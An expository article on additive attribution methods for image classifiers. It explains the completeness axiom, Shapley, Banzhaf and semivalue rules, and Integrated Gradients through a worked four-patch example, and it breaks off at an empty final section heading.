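# Additive attribution: requiring that an anchor value plus pixel attributions equal a network's output

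## The equation and a small worked example

Additive attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, such a method takes the output for a reference image, often a plain black one, and gives every pixel of the explained image a signed number. The reference output plus the pixel numbers must equal the output being explained. Developers use these explanations to debug networks, and the explanations may also help people who rely on a network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) mentions a doctor who could see which part of a medical image led to a prediction. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree about the same image, but most aim for a correct total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this "the closest the field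 has to a universal target".

### What a classifier outputs and what a method returns

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one number for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "fireboat". In a typical neural network, the last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

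An attribution method explains one of these numbers at a time, the network output f(x) for an image x. Researchers differ over whether f(x) should be a logit or a probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compares the two for methods that use gradients, the rates at which an output changes as a pixel changes. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, while Sarpong and Commey use the logit. The choice matters because the probability of "cat" can rise when only the logit of "dog" has fallen. The logit of a single class is the more common choice and is simpler to reason about.

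A pixel attribution is the signed number that a method assigns to one pixel, or one patch of neighbouring pixels, for one output on one image. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, a heatmap in the shape of the image with red for pixels that raise the chosen output and blue for pixels that suppress it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats a positive number as evidence that the class is present in the image and a negative number as evidence against it.

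### The equation and its names

The requirement on these numbers is a single equation:

f(x) = anchor value + sum of attributions

In symbols, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ, where φ₁ to φₙ are the attributions of the n pixels and φ₀ is the anchor value. The anchor value is the network's output for the anchor input, a reference image with which the method compares the explained image. Many papers call the anchor input the baseline. If a method uses a collection of reference images, φ₀ is the average output over the collection. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives both versions in its definition of additive attributions.

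Sundararajan and colleagues justify the anchor by appealing to how people ordinarily assign blame. When people blame an event on a cause, they compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, also report a formal reason, which is that completeness without an anchor leads to a contradiction. For example, if a network outputs 5 for every possible image, no pixel influences the output, so every attribution should be zero. Without an anchor value, however, the attributions would have to sum to 5.

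The equation goes by several names. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness and suggest a black image as the anchor for object recognition. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents the DeepLIFT method, calls it summation-to-delta, where delta is the difference between the network's output and its output for a reference input that the user picks. Game theorists call it efficiency, meaning that the payments to the players of a game must add up to what the whole group earns. Their anchor is the value of the empty group, which is zero by convention. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and use the average output over the data as the anchor value. Ancona and colleagues note that completeness, summation-to-delta and efficiency are the same property, and Sarpong and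 Commey group the other names under the same heading.

The conservation law of Bach and colleagues, f(x) = R₁ + … + Rₙ, looks different from the other equations because it has no anchor term. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. The anchor value is implicitly 0. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose output is above zero when the class is present and below zero when it is absent, so an output of zero marks the greatest uncertainty, and they measure each pixel's contribution from that point. As a result, the pixel attributions must include any constant in the network. In their example of a linear classifier with a constant b and V pixels, each pixel receives b/V on top of its own term, even if it has no influence on the output.

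One can compute whether a method meets the requirement. For each explained input, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a "completeness delta", which is the sum of the attributions minus the difference between the output and the anchor value. On synthetic data, the paper divides the total size of these deltas by the total size of the output differences. On two biological datasets, it reports only the absolute delta, because many output differences are close to zero and would make the ratio misleading.

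### A sum for one image and an additive model

Lundberg and Lee recast the equation as a small model of its own. Their explanation model has a switch z for each pixel or patch, set to 1 if the patch appears as it does in the image and to 0 if the anchor takes its place:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Methods differ in how they switch a patch off. LIME, one of the six earlier methods that Lundberg and Lee fit into this form, replaces the patch with an average of its neighbours, while DeepLIFT replaces it with the reference value. Local accuracy requires g to equal f(x) only when every switch is at 1. If φ₀ is the output for the anchor input, g also matches the network when every switch is at 0. There are 2ⁿ settings for n patches, and the equation doesn't require g to match the network at any of the others.

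Requiring a model itself to be additive is a much stronger condition than requiring its attributions to add up for each image. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) defines a generalised additive model of order 1 as a constant plus one function per input, f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). The functions can have any shape, but each pixel's contribution depends only on that pixel's value. Attributions that add up for one image need not have this property. Bordt and von Luxburg note that an input's Shapley value, an attribution from game theory, also depends on the values of the other inputs, so the same pixel with the same colour can receive different attributions in two images.

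The two ideas coincide in the simplest case. Suppose the network is linear, with a constant b and a weight w for each pixel:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Write x′ for the anchor input and subtract its output. The constant cancels, and what remains is

f(x) − f(x′) = w₁(x₁ − x₁′) + … + wₙ(xₙ − xₙ′)

Each term contains one pixel, so each pixel's attribution is its weight times its change from the anchor. If the anchor is a collection of images, the mean value of each pixel takes the place of x′, and the anchor value becomes b plus the sum of the weights times the means. (Lundberg and Lee print b alone as the anchor value in their version of this result, which gives the right total only when the weighted means sum to zero.)

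Ancona and colleagues use an example from finance to distinguish an input's weight from its attribution. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, so investing $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second yields $115,000. With zero as the anchor, the first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper mistakenly gives $1,000). The second investment has a much larger weight but a much smaller attribution. Ancona and colleagues also prove that the five methods they compare give the same answer when the model is linear. The answers can differ for non-linear models, such as deep networks.

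### Four patches

A very small non-linear network is enough to show where the trouble lies. Take an image with four patches, A, B, C and D. Each is either present (1) or blank (0), and the network output is

f = 1 + 2A + 6ABC

There are sixteen possible images, and they produce only three different outputs.

| Patches present | Number of images | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A absent, any of the others | 8 | 1 |
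| A present, at least one of B and C absent | 6 | 3 |
| A, B and C all present | 2 | 9 |

Let the blank image be the anchor. It scores 1 and the full image scores 9, so the attributions of the four patches must sum to 8.

Patch D does not occur in the formula. Its presence never changes the output, and the obvious attribution for it is 0. The 2 is almost as easy. Patch A adds 2 to a blank image, and this part of the output is there whatever happens to the other patches. Taimeskhanov and Garreau supply a proof for such cases: if a function depends on a single variable, any method that satisfies completeness and gives nothing to variables without influence must give the whole change to that variable. The term 2A is a function of this kind. If the attributions for a sum of functions are also the sums of the attributions, a property called linearity, then A keeps its 2 when the network adds the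 second term. (Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves think these requirements too restrictive taken together, and keep only linearity in their own framework.)

The 6 is harder to attribute because it appears only when A, B and C are all present. Any one of the three patches could be credited with all of it, since blanking that patch removes the 6, or with none of it, since the patch can't produce the 6 without the other two. The formula gives no basis for choosing between these attributions.

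An interaction is a part of the output that appears only when several pixels are present together. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, separate interactions from the rest by expanding the network output around the anchor into a sum of terms and sorting the terms by the pixels they contain. A term with one pixel is an independent effect. A term with several is an interaction effect, and it drops to zero as soon as one of its pixels returns to its anchor value. Their toy example, a network that scores a scene as a study room using 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, has the same structure as the four patches. They hold that a faithful method should give the independent 3 entirely to the book, divide the 2 only among the objects involved, and distribute all of it. These requirements don't determine how much of the 2 each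 object gets. The Shapley value gives the book a third of it, for a total of 3⅔. A method that masks one object at a time gives the book the whole 2, for a total of 5, but it also gives 2 each to the desk and the lamp, so its attributions sum to 9 although the output changed by 5.

In the four-patch example, many sets of attributions add up to the required 8. Patches A, B, C and D could get 4, 2, 2 and 0, or 2, 3, 3 and 0, or A could get all 8. Giving every patch 2 also works, although D has no effect on the output. Bach and colleagues warned early on that a decomposition satisfying their conservation law need not be unique or meaningful. Their counterexample is a rule for linear classifiers that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's term. If one pixel adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 3, the output is 2, and the rule gives the first pixel 1.25 and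 the second 0.75. The total is correct, but the second pixel gets a positive score even though it lowers the output.

Suppose the attributions are 4, 2, 2 and 0. The explanation model is then g = 1 + 4A + 2B + 2C. It is right for the blank image and the full one, but wrong for twelve of the sixteen images. With only A and B present, for example, it gives 7 where the network gives 3, and with only B and C present it gives 5 where the network gives 1. No attributions would be right for all sixteen. To be right for each patch on its own, they would have to be 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the prediction for the full image would then be 3 instead of 9. Ancona and colleagues make the general point that one number per pixel gives too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions.

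### Interventions

Blanking only patch B in the full image lowers the output from 9 to 3. This is an intervention, which means that someone sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism, here the network, as it is. Anyone who can run the network can do this. Intervening on the scene itself is different, because removing the lamp from a real study room and photographing the room again would change not only the lamp's pixels but also the shadows on the desk and the brightness of the wall.

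Sarpong and Commey advise against reading an attribution as the result of one or the other for most methods. They argue that these methods produce associations relative to a chosen reference, which become causal only under assumptions that authors seldom state. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), which lists completeness among the properties of a well-known attribution method, treats attribution as a causal problem from its subtitle onwards.

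Why should anyone want attributions that add up, when so many different splits of the 8 do? And can we learn anything about causes from a split that adds up, either about how changing pixels affects the output or about the world that the image shows?

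## Why game theorists require the shares to add up

The requirement that attributions add up predates machine learning and comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. Game theorists have practical reasons for it, but researchers disagree about whether any of those reasons still apply when the members are pixels.

### A game and four axioms

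A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that any group S of players can earn without the others. The empty group earns nothing. Player i's marginal contribution to a group S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the group's earnings when i joins. An allocation rule takes the value function and returns one share for each player.

An image can be a game whose players are its patches. The value v(S) of a set S of patches is the network's output with only those patches present, minus the anchor value. For the four-patch network, v = 2A + 6ABC, so the full set of patches has value 8.

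In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley listed the properties that a fair allocation rule should have. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, state them as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares of all players sum to what the full group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same amount to every group get the same share.
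- Null player: a player who never changes what a group earns gets nothing.
- Linearity, or additivity: the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game, and doubling every amount in a game doubles every share.

Efficiency is easy to justify when people divide money. If three firms have earned 8 million together, there isn't enough money to pay them shares that sum to 9 million. Shares that sum to 7 million leave a million unclaimed, which one firm could have had without taking anything from the others. This is why economists also call the axiom Pareto optimality. Towns that share the bill for a waterworks are likewise left with a debt if their payments fall short of the bill, and someone is overcharged if the payments exceed it.

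In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) call efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, which they contrast with describing what a player can expect from a particular role in a game. In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) similarly say that efficiency is a must in cost sharing but that researchers who measure voting power don't require it. How often a voter would decide the outcome is not a share of a fixed sum.

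### Contributions along an order

Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, and each receives on arrival the marginal contribution to the group already inside. The first receives v(1) − v(∅), the second v(1,2) − v(1), the third v(1,2,3) − v(1,2), and so on. When we add up these payments, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only v(everyone) − v(∅) remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it proves that the contributions along any order sum to the total. (The same cancellation, with infinitely small steps in place of whole players, underlies the continuous versions of Shapley's rule.)

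Patch D contributes 0 wherever it enters, so six orders are enough for the example.

| Order of entry | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The last row is the Shapley value. It averages each player's marginal contribution over all n! orders with equal weight:

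φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

One can also group the orders by the set S of players who come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange S and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the players who come after i, so

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

For four patches, the weight is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three other patches, and 1/12 for each of the six sets that contain one or two of them.

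### What efficiency adds to the other axioms

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. A short version of the proof starts from the fact that any value function is a sum of interactions and single-player terms, as 2A + 6ABC already is. By linearity, the shares can be found for each term separately and then added. The term 2A goes entirely to A, by Taimeskhanov and Garreau's argument for functions of one variable. In the term 6ABC, patch D is a null player and gets 0. The other three patches are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. Efficiency requires these shares to sum to 6, so each is 2. Without efficiency, the three shares would still be equal but could have any size.

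Doubling every Shapley value gives 8, 4, 4 and 0. These values still satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom, but they sum to 16 instead of 8, which violates efficiency. Without that axiom, one can freely choose, for each k, what fraction of a k-patch interaction each member patch receives.

| Rule | Fraction for each member of a k-patch interaction | A, B, C, D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
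| Shapley value | 1/k | 4, 2, 2, 0 | 8 |
| Twice the Shapley value | 2/k | 8, 4, 4, 0 | 16 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ | 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 6.5 |
| Occlusion score | 1 | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 20 |

The occlusion score is the drop in output when one patch returns to its anchor and all the others stay. The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting. It averages a player's marginal contribution with equal weight over all subsets of the other players:

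βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ over all S without i of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The three patches other than A have eight subsets. A contributes 8 to the two that contain both B and C and 2 to each of the other six, so its Banzhaf value is 28/8 = 3.5. Patch B contributes 6 in two of its eight cases and nothing in the rest, so its value is 1.5. The values of all the patches sum to 6.5 instead of 8. Multiplying them by 8/6.5 would restore the total, but the rescaled rule would no longer be linear.

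Banzhaf values can sum to less or more than the actual change in output, depending on the network. If an effect appears only when ten patches are all present, their values sum to just 10/512 of that effect, about 2 per cent. The sum is too high for a network that outputs 1 when at least two of three patches are present and 0 otherwise. Each patch changes the output in two of the four possible combinations of the other two, so its Banzhaf value is ½. The three values sum to 1.5, but adding all three patches raises the output by only 1.

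Dubey and colleagues dropped efficiency, kept linearity and symmetry, and added two conditions to keep the answers sensible. If no player's contribution depends on the others, each player must get their own contribution. If no player lowers a group's earnings by joining it, no share may be negative. They worked out which rules satisfy these conditions and called them semivalues. Twice the Shapley value isn't a semivalue, because it would give A 4 instead of 2 for the term 2A.

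Every semivalue corresponds to a probability distribution for a number t between 0 and 1. A player's share is its average marginal contribution when t is drawn from that distribution and each other player is present independently with probability t. For the four patches, a fixed t gives A an expected share of 2 + 6t² and gives B and C 6t² each, so the shares sum to 2 + 18t². The Banzhaf value always uses t = ½, which gives a sum of 6.5. The occlusion score uses t = 1, which gives 20. The Shapley value draws t uniformly from 0 to 1, so t² averages ⅓ and the sum is 8.

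A fixed t of about 0.58 would also make the shares add up to 8 here, but for an interaction of two patches the shares would exceed the total by about 15 per cent. Dubey and colleagues state that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose shares add up to the total in every game.

### Many rules add up

Efficiency singles out the Shapley value only when combined with the other axioms. Efficiency alone allows a great many rules, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes two large families of them.

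The Weber set contains every rule that averages marginal contributions over orders, whatever the probability of each order. All these rules are efficient, because the contributions telescope in each order. If A always enters before B and C, and B enters before C half the time, the shares are 2, 3, 3 and 0. If A always enters last, it gets all 8. The Shapley value is the rule in this set that makes every order equally likely. Il Idrissi and colleagues mention a proposal to favor some orders instead, choosing the probabilities to reflect prior knowledge of causes among the inputs.

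The Harsanyi set starts from interactions, measured by Harsanyi dividends. A group's dividend is what it earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. Patch A alone has a dividend of 2. Patches A and B together earn 2, which A's dividend already covers, so their dividend is 0. Patches A, B and C earn 8, and subtracting A's 2 leaves a dividend of 6. A rule in the Harsanyi set divides each dividend among the members of its group in any nonnegative proportions that sum to one. Since all the dividends sum to what the full group earns, so do the shares. Dividing each dividend equally gives the Shapley value. If A instead receives half of the 6 and B and C a quarter each, the shares are 5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.

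For this network, the two families allow the same splits. Patch A gets its own 2 plus any part of the 6, and B and C divide the rest of the 6. Neither family allows the split 2, 2, 2 and 2, because D never contributes anything and belongs to no group with a dividend.

Il Idrissi and colleagues give a case in which another efficient rule does better than Shapley's. A model adds two inputs, X₁ + X₂, and doesn't use a third, X₃, which is correlated with X₁. The variance of the model's output is to be divided among the three inputs. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley shares are 34, 50 and 16 per cent, so X₃ gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. X₃ isn't a null player in this game, since knowing it helps to predict the output. A rule called proportional marginal effects assigns 50, 50 and 0 per cent. Both rules distribute the whole variance, so efficiency is not a reason to choose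 one over the other.

### When nobody is paid

The argument from fair division fails for networks because a logit is not money to be shared out. If a method assigns 6.5 to the four patches when the output rose by 8, the missing 1.5 deprives no patch of anything, and no one has to make it up. Efficiency therefore needs another defence.

Il Idrissi and colleagues separate the choice of a value function from the rule that condenses its 2ⁿ values into n shares. Shapley's axioms concern only the rule, and no rule can repair a badly chosen value function. They conclude that the axioms as a group do little to justify an attribution method, with the exception of efficiency, which ties the attributions to the quantity that someone wants to explain. In their view, SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee built on Shapley values, became popular because it decomposes a prediction, and users care less about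 how it averages.

This is a good reason to want the total to be right. A share of 4 out of 8 has a unit and a whole. But Il Idrissi and colleagues' heading for this argument, "Efficiency is all you need", overstates it, because the split 2, 2, 2 and 2 also adds up to 8 and is wrong about patch D.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom more modestly, in a passage that Karczmarz and colleagues quote. They regard it as a check that a method accounts for everything, which is desirable if someone uses the score as a number and not only to pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums. A premium is a price, so this case is closer to cost sharing than an image classifier that only reports its highest-scoring class.

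Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that the axioms suit explanation at all. They mainly object to additivity, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". Without it, every player who contributes anything could get the same share. In the example, A, B and C would get 2⅔ each, which satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom but doesn't show that A adds something on its own. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity prevents this for additive models, but argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for models that multiply their inputs. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that average zero, and their values are 10 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each input gets 2.5, however different their sizes.

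Another objection from Kumar and colleagues concerns the total directly. They borrow a case from the philosophy of explanation, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it carries at least one of two mutations. When a beetle carries both, people prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, because the wings would not have grown without it, whereas one mutation would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with splitting the outcome additively among the three factors. If we score long wings as 1 and anything else as 0, the Shapley value gives the temperature ⅔ and each mutation ⅙. This ranking agrees with the preferred explanation, so the conflict is over the mutations' two sixths, which an efficient rule has to give to some factor.

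Efficiency also makes the shares depend on who counts as a player. Kumar and colleagues consider adding an exact copy of the second feature to a two-feature model, under a value function that treats knowing the copy as equivalent to knowing the original. Suppose that neither original feature is worth anything alone and that together they are worth 6. With two players, each gets 3. With the copy included, the first feature gets 4, and the second and its copy get 1 each, even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

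Images raise this problem whenever someone chooses a patch size. Suppose we cut patch B into two halves and the network needs both, so the interaction now has four members. The Shapley value gives 3.5 to A and 1.5 each to C and the two halves of B. Together the halves of B get 3, up from 2, and C drops from 2 to 1.5, although the network and the image are the same. The Banzhaf value gives each half of B 0.75, which adds up to the 1.5 that B had before. This property, 2-efficiency, replaces efficiency among the axioms for the Banzhaf value. It keeps the total the same only for the patch that was cut, as A drops from 3.5 to 2.75 and C from 1.5 to 0.75.

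Attributions can also have the correct total and still rank features misleadingly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no irreducible rule that explains the prediction. A rule is irreducible if it would no longer explain the prediction after losing any of its conditions. The paper proves that, for functions of any number of yes-or-no variables, irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. Shapley values always sum to the total, so checking the sum would not reveal these failures.

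### The case for Banzhaf values

If the attributions need not add up to the total, methods can be compared on other grounds, and Karczmarz and colleagues argue that these favour the Banzhaf value. It has a plain meaning, the expected change in the prediction when a feature is added to a random selection of the others. The Shapley value also weights each contribution by the number of orders in which it occurs. They see no reason why the order of a person's features should matter, since "man, 40" and "40, man" describe the same person.

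Their evidence comes from tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees. For T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, their Banzhaf algorithm takes time proportional to T × L, plus a small term for the number of features. Their improved algorithm for Shapley values takes time proportional to T × L × D, and the earlier standard one T × L × D². Rounding errors were also a problem for Shapley values. On one dataset, with trees only four levels deep, different implementations disagreed about the order of the ten most important features. In an artificial example with trees about 50 levels deep, the errors would be larger than the Shapley values themselves, while the errors in the Banzhaf values remained negligible.

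The Shapley and Banzhaf values also ranked features similarly. On three of the four datasets, the 20 most important features were in the same order on average. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also describes the rankings as often similar in practice, but notes that Banzhaf values generally don't add up to the total. The rankings can differ, however. If patch D added 1.8 to the output by itself, it would rank below B by Shapley value (1.8 against 2) but above B by Banzhaf value (1.8 against 1.5).

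The advantage in speed doesn't carry over to image networks so easily. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that computing any of these values exactly may require the output for all 2ⁿ subsets. An image cut into 14 by 14 patches has about 10⁵⁹ subsets. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a random sample of subsets, and under the sampling scheme that Liu and colleagues study, the same sample can be used to estimate several kinds of value. Estimating Shapley values by sampling complete orders conveniently preserves efficiency. The estimates have exactly the right sum, however few orders one samples, because the contributions in each order telescope.

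Robustness is a stronger argument. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats an allocation rule as a matrix that converts the outputs for all subsets of d patches into d attributions. The spectral norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which the rule can magnify a change in the outputs, when changes in outputs and attributions are measured by Euclidean length. Among semivalues, this factor ranges from 1/2^(d/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value to √(d + 1) for the occlusion score. Among the rules in the Weber set, it ranges from √(2/d) for the Shapley value to √(2 + 2cos(π/(d + 1))), which is slightly less than 2. With four patches, the factor is 0.5 for the Banzhaf value, 0.71 for the Shapley value and 2.24 for the occlusion score.

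The difference comes from how the two values weight the eight comparisons for a patch. The Banzhaf value gives each comparison a weight of 1/8, so errors in single outputs tend to average out. The Shapley value puts half its weight on two comparisons, the one with no other patch present and the one with all the others present.

How much this matters depends on how one measures the disturbance. If one measures it by the largest change in any single output, Lin and colleagues prove the same bound for all three rules, which is that the attributions move by at most 2√d times that change. Their main theorems use this bound. They also describe their bounds as often too cautious, so rules with equal bounds may not be equally stable. Robustness can't be the only aim, since a rule that always returns zero is perfectly robust. Among the rules in the Weber set, whose shares all add up to the total,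 the Shapley value has the lowest spectral norm, which is a good reason to choose it if one wants both the total and stability by that measure.

### Several outputs at once

So far each explanation has concerned the logit of a single class. Biccari and colleagues prove that when Shapley's axioms are applied to lists of outputs, the only rule that satisfies them computes ordinary Shapley values for each output separately. A joint rule that let a patch's effect on "dog" influence its attribution for "cat" would therefore violate at least one axiom.

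The short proof of uniqueness carries over almost unchanged. The 6 in 6ABC becomes a list of changes, say +6 for "cat" and −3 for "dog". Patch D still gets zero for both outputs, and symmetry still gives A, B and C identical lists. These must sum to the original list, so each patch gets +2 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Uniqueness again depends on efficiency. Without it, one could subtract half of each patch's "dog" attribution from its "cat" attribution and still satisfy the other three axioms. Each patch would then get 2.5 for "cat", and the attributions would sum to 7.5 even though the logit rose by 6.

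Biccari and colleagues present the result as conditional. Joint explanations are possible if one relaxes an axiom, for instance by requiring only some weighted combination of the outputs to add up. A developer who wants to know why a network scores "cat" above "dog" doesn't need to relax any axiom, because the difference between the two logits is itself a single number, 9 in this case. By linearity, each patch's share of that difference is its "cat" attribution minus its "dog" attribution, or 3.

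## How attribution methods for networks reach the total

Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels. Two other families of methods use the network's internals instead. One adds up gradients along a path from the anchor input to the image being explained. The other passes the output back through the layers to the pixels. Both are designed to produce attributions that add up to the right total, but they can miss it in practice.

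### Why one gradient is not enough

In a linear network, each pixel's attribution is its weight times its change from the anchor. In a non-linear network, gradients are the closest equivalent to those weights, so an obvious first attempt is to multiply each pixel's gradient by its change from the anchor. When the anchor is zero, researchers call this gradient × input.

Sundararajan and colleagues show how it fails with a network that has one input:

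f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. A network with one input x can use ReLU to produce an output that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. A pixel that helped raise a class score to its maximum can lose its credit in the same way.

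The four-patch network has the opposite problem. Suppose its formula, 1 + 2A + 6ABC, also holds for dimmed patches, so that A = 0.5 means patch A at half strength. For the full image, the gradient is 2 + 6BC = 8 for A and 6 each for B and C. These gradients equal the occlusion scores and sum to 20, although the output rose by only 8.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the single gradient with an average. Let α run from 0 to 1, and let the image at stage α be x′ + α(x − x′), where x′ is the anchor input. With a black anchor, the explained image gradually brightens from black to its normal appearance. By the chain rule, the output changes along this path at the rate

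d/dα f(x′ + α(x − x′)) = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

with the gradients taken at stage α. Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes f(x) − f(x′). The right side becomes a sum with one term for each pixel, and that term is the pixel's attribution:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions therefore sum to the output minus the anchor value, a property called completeness. Each pixel's attribution is its change from the anchor multiplied by its average gradient along the path. The same argument works for curved paths if one replaces xᵢ − xᵢ′ with the pixel's rate of change at each point on the path and moves this factor inside the integral.

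In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. In the four-patch example, every patch has strength α at stage α. The gradient for A is 2 + 6α², which averages 4, and the gradients for B and C are both 6α², which averages 2. Integrated Gradients gives 4, 2, 2 and 0, the same as the Shapley values.

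The proof assumes that the gradients exist along the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a case where they don't. The output is the larger of two pixels, and the path runs from an anchor where both pixels are 0 to an image where both are 1. The function has a crease wherever the two pixels are equal, which is true along the whole path, so its gradient is undefined there. Sundararajan and colleagues state their result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. This function meets that condition, but the proof also needs the function to be differentiable almost everywhere along the path.

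Economists knew this formula long before machine learning researchers did. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley studied how to share a cost among participants with different demands, such as towns that order different amounts of water from one waterworks. Under their rule, each town pays its demand times the average marginal cost as all the demands grow in proportion from zero to their final size. Integrated Gradients applies the same rule but replaces the demands with pixel values and the cost with the network's output.

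*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) explains how integrated gradients extend the ordinary Shapley value. If each pixel's change from the anchor is divided into many small steps, and each step is treated as a separate player, then an order of entry is a zigzag route from the anchor to the image. As the steps become smaller, a random route stays closer to the straight line, and if the function is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of each pixel's steps approaches that pixel's integrated gradient.

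### Two complete answers for one function

Applying the Shapley value without dividing the pixels into smaller parts gives a different method, which Sundararajan and Najmi call baseline Shapley. It switches each pixel from its anchor value to its final value in a single step. The two methods agree on the four-patch network because of that network's formula, as a smaller function shows.

For f = x²y at x = 1 and y = 1, with zero as the anchor, the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path, both inputs equal α, which runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for x is 2xy = 2α², which averages ⅔, and the gradient for y is x² = α², which averages ⅓, so x gets ⅔ and y gets ⅓. Under baseline Shapley, the first input to enter contributes nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second contributes 1. Each input is second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½, and the attributions sum to 1 under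 both methods.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the general rule for how two methods divide a product of powers when the anchor is zero. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, while baseline Shapley divides it equally among the inputs that occur in it. For x¹⁰⁰y, Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x, and baseline Shapley attributes half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive because x is a factor a hundred times.

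There is also an argument for the equal split. Suppose the four-patch network were 1 + 2A + 6A²BC. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the outputs for all sixteen images would stay the same, and so would the baseline Shapley values. Integrated Gradients, however, would give 5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The two networks differ only in how they respond to dimmed patches, which may never occur in the images the network has to classify. But baseline Shapley evaluates the network on images that are part photograph and part black, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic than a photograph at lower brightness.

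Another example is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and an anchor of zero. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, which is the one that limits it, and baseline Shapley gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. (Sundararajan and Najmi report baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the inputs 5 and 1, but their own definition gives ½ each there too.)

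### What singles out Integrated Gradients

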